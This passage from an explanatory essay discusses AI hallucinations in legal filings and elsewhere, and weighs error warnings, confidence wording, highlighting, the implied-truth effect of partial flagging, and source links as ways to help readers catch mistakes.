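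The total has roughly tripled since late December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712. But growth may be slowing, as Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the number of new cases fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. They also leave out many errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, notes that many invented citations go unnoticed and that judges don't mention all the ones they find. Most decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

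Among the American cases, Vaquill counts 885 entries that involve people representing themselves and 587 that involve lawyers. Someone without a lawyer may not know where to look up a case. Lawyers do, and the rules of professional conduct require them to read the cases they cite, as a law librarian explains in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), after a law clerk found invented quotations in a Louisiana lawyer's first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were invented or misrepresented.

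These cases suggest splitting m into two parts:

m = 1 − c × s

Here c is the chance that the reader checks the statement, and s is the chance that the check finds the error. A lawyer who looks up 70% of citations and recognises every fake among them misses 30% of the fakes, and needs a reason to check the rest. A patient who checks every dose but finds only 30% of the errors misses 70%, and needs a better way of checking.

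A detector that reads the model's activations could prompt the lawyer to check, but a search of a case-law database can show directly whether a case exists. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. Models can still hallucinate when they have access to legal documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer.

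### Warnings, cautious wording and highlights

The simplest remedy is a general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", but it doesn't help readers decide which sentences to check. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the warning didn't change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better, and helped them find errors in three kinds of task.

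#### Saying how sure the model is

A service could also have the model express its uncertainty in words. Steyvers and colleagues had models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely, whichever model's explanations they were reading.

The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's actual confidence by keeping only the judgments in which the two happened to match. In those, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they didn't choose more correct answers themselves. This is likely because knowing that answer A is doubtful doesn't tell a novice whether B, C or D is right. A warning is much more useful to someone who has another way to find the answer.

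#### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting uncertain information works well when people can check it. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes an early experiment in which 120 people used a search tool based on GPT-3 to compare cars. For some of them, the tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less. In the hardest task, 26% of people chose the right car without colours, 53% with red highlights, and 58% when the tool also coloured green the numbers the model had rated more probable. Most of the gain came from people who saw a red number and searched again.

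The researchers arranged the hardest task so that the tool's mistakes would usually appear in red. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people treat an error the tool fails to flag. In the version with both colours, a confident error would have appeared in green.

Other studies disagree about how highlights affect trust. Li and Aral found that colouring text by the model's confidence reduced people's trust in an answer and their willingness to share it, even when the colour indicated high confidence. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) tested six ways of displaying scores for factual accuracy, and all six increased people's trust in the model. Trust rose among people who initially doubted the answer and fell among those who initially trusted it. The scores may have corrected both groups, but extreme first ratings also tend to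 move towards the middle when people rate something again.

### When a missing flag looks like approval

If a service highlights some doubtful statements, readers may assume that it has checked the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that people who saw fact-checkers' warnings on some false news headlines were more likely to believe headlines without warnings.

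It is reasonable for readers to trust a statement more when a detector doesn't flag it. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 statements are true, and a detector flags 70% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. That leaves 720 true statements and 60 false ones unflagged, so an unflagged statement has a 92% chance of being true, up from 80% before the check. A reader who understands the detector perfectly should therefore trust all the unflagged statements more, including the 60 false ones. Pennycook and colleagues prove a similar result for readers who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, whatever they believed at first and however accurate they think the fact-checkers are.

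#### The headline experiments

In the first study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average accuracy rating of a false headline was 0.220 in the group without warnings. In the group with warnings, it was 0.187 for labelled false headlines and 0.229 for unlabelled ones. The increase for unlabelled headlines was small, but it was about a third as large as the warning's effect on labelled ones. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing label meant, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified the headline.

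The second study used a more obvious warning, a red "FALSE" stamp, on three-quarters of the false headlines. It asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing:

| | No warnings | Some false headlines stamped |
|---|---:|---:|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The warnings still did more good than harm. Across all the false headlines, stamped or not, the share that people would consider sharing fell from 29.8% to about 21%. If the effects on stamped and unstamped headlines stayed the same size, the warnings would raise that share only if fewer than about a third of the false headlines had a stamp. But the effect on unstamped headlines would probably shrink in that case, because a missing stamp means less when stamps are rare.

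A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on three-quarters of the true headlines. This removed the effect and slightly reversed it, because people could tell that a headline without a stamp was unchecked. A chatbot could do the same by marking which statements it has compared with a source. A low score from a probe wouldn't justify such a mark, because a confident error can also get a low score.

#### How an imperfect detector changes checking

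Some of the evidence about chatbot answers, as opposed to headlines, is only a warning from researchers. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may think the unhighlighted text has been checked, and that this problem is worst for confident errors. *HoT* (2025), which has models highlight the facts that support their answers, raises a similar concern. When another model rated the highlights, it gave the highest confidence rating to 73% of those in wrong answers and 79% of those in correct answers, so a reader would see almost as much reassurance in either case.

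*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, provides more direct evidence. When AI images had labels, people more often believed false posts illustrated with unlabelled, human-made pictures.

The harm depends on how much checking people give up. Suppose a detector flags 70% of errors, and readers either check or disregard every statement it flags and always find the error when they check. If they check a share c′ of the unflagged statements, they miss (1 − 0.7) × (1 − c′) of all errors. The table shows three hypothetical readers.

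| Reader | Statements checked, no detector | Unflagged statements checked, with detector | Errors missed, no detector | Errors missed, with detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful | 90% | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| Casual | 40% | 10% | 60% | 27% |
| Never checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 30% |

The detector makes the careful reader worse off because it replaces checking that caught more errors. It would have to flag more than 80% of errors to help them. It greatly helps the reader who never checks, because they have no checking to give up. This supports the view that detection matters most when the reader can't check, but it also means that a company shouldn't assume a tool that helps the public will help its specialists.

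### Harm to people who never see the answer

The expected-harm argument covers only the harm done when a reader acts on a mistake, but some answers are dangerous because they are correct. Accurate instructions for making a nerve agent could kill people who never see the conversation. Knowing more helps a reader avoid a false dose, but it doesn't protect these people, and it may even increase the danger to them, because a chemist who notices an error in the instructions can correct it.

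The damage can also be great enough to outweigh its rarity. If one answer in 10 million caused a billion units of harm, the expected harm would be 100 units per answer, more than five times the patient's 18. Whether a service should spend more on detecting dangerous instructions or false statements therefore depends mostly on p and D, which differ widely between products. The operators of a pharmacy chatbot and a general assistant could reasonably make opposite choices.

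False statements hurt other people too. Invented citations waste the opposing side's time and money, as a New York judge warned in a ruling quoted by The Straits Times. They can also get past a court. In a May 2026 case in Charlotin's database, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order over invented citations, and the entry lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. The people at risk in such cases depend on someone else to check the citations.

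### Giving readers a source instead of stopping the answer

A reader who can't judge a statement may still be able to judge its source, so linking to sources could help more than stopping the response. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of sources with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared chatbot responses. Adding sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on correct ones, whereas stopping a response can only reduce reliance on wrong answers. Explanations were less useful because they increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. The paper suggests that an explanation can make an answer feel complete, while a source makes it easier to check.

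However, Li and Aral found that references increased trust by the same amount whether they were valid or invented. The two results may differ because Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted a response, which gave them little reason to open a link, while the other experiment asked people to find the right answer. A service that adds links should therefore confirm that each page exists and supports the statement before showing the link.

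Stopping the answer may also harm a novice more than an expert. A pharmacist can open a reference book, but a patient may have nobody to ask at night and may turn to a worse source, or guess. The first example assigned both readers a loss of 20 units for a wrongful stop. If the patient's loss were about 129 units, roughly an eighth of the damage from a wrong dose, the detector would no longer be worth using. The loss could be large, because a service that stops answers using the best probes for false names and dates loses around half of the model's correct answers. For a question about a dose, the service could instead hold back the number and link to the manufacturer's leaflet, so the patient can find the right dose even if the alarm was false.
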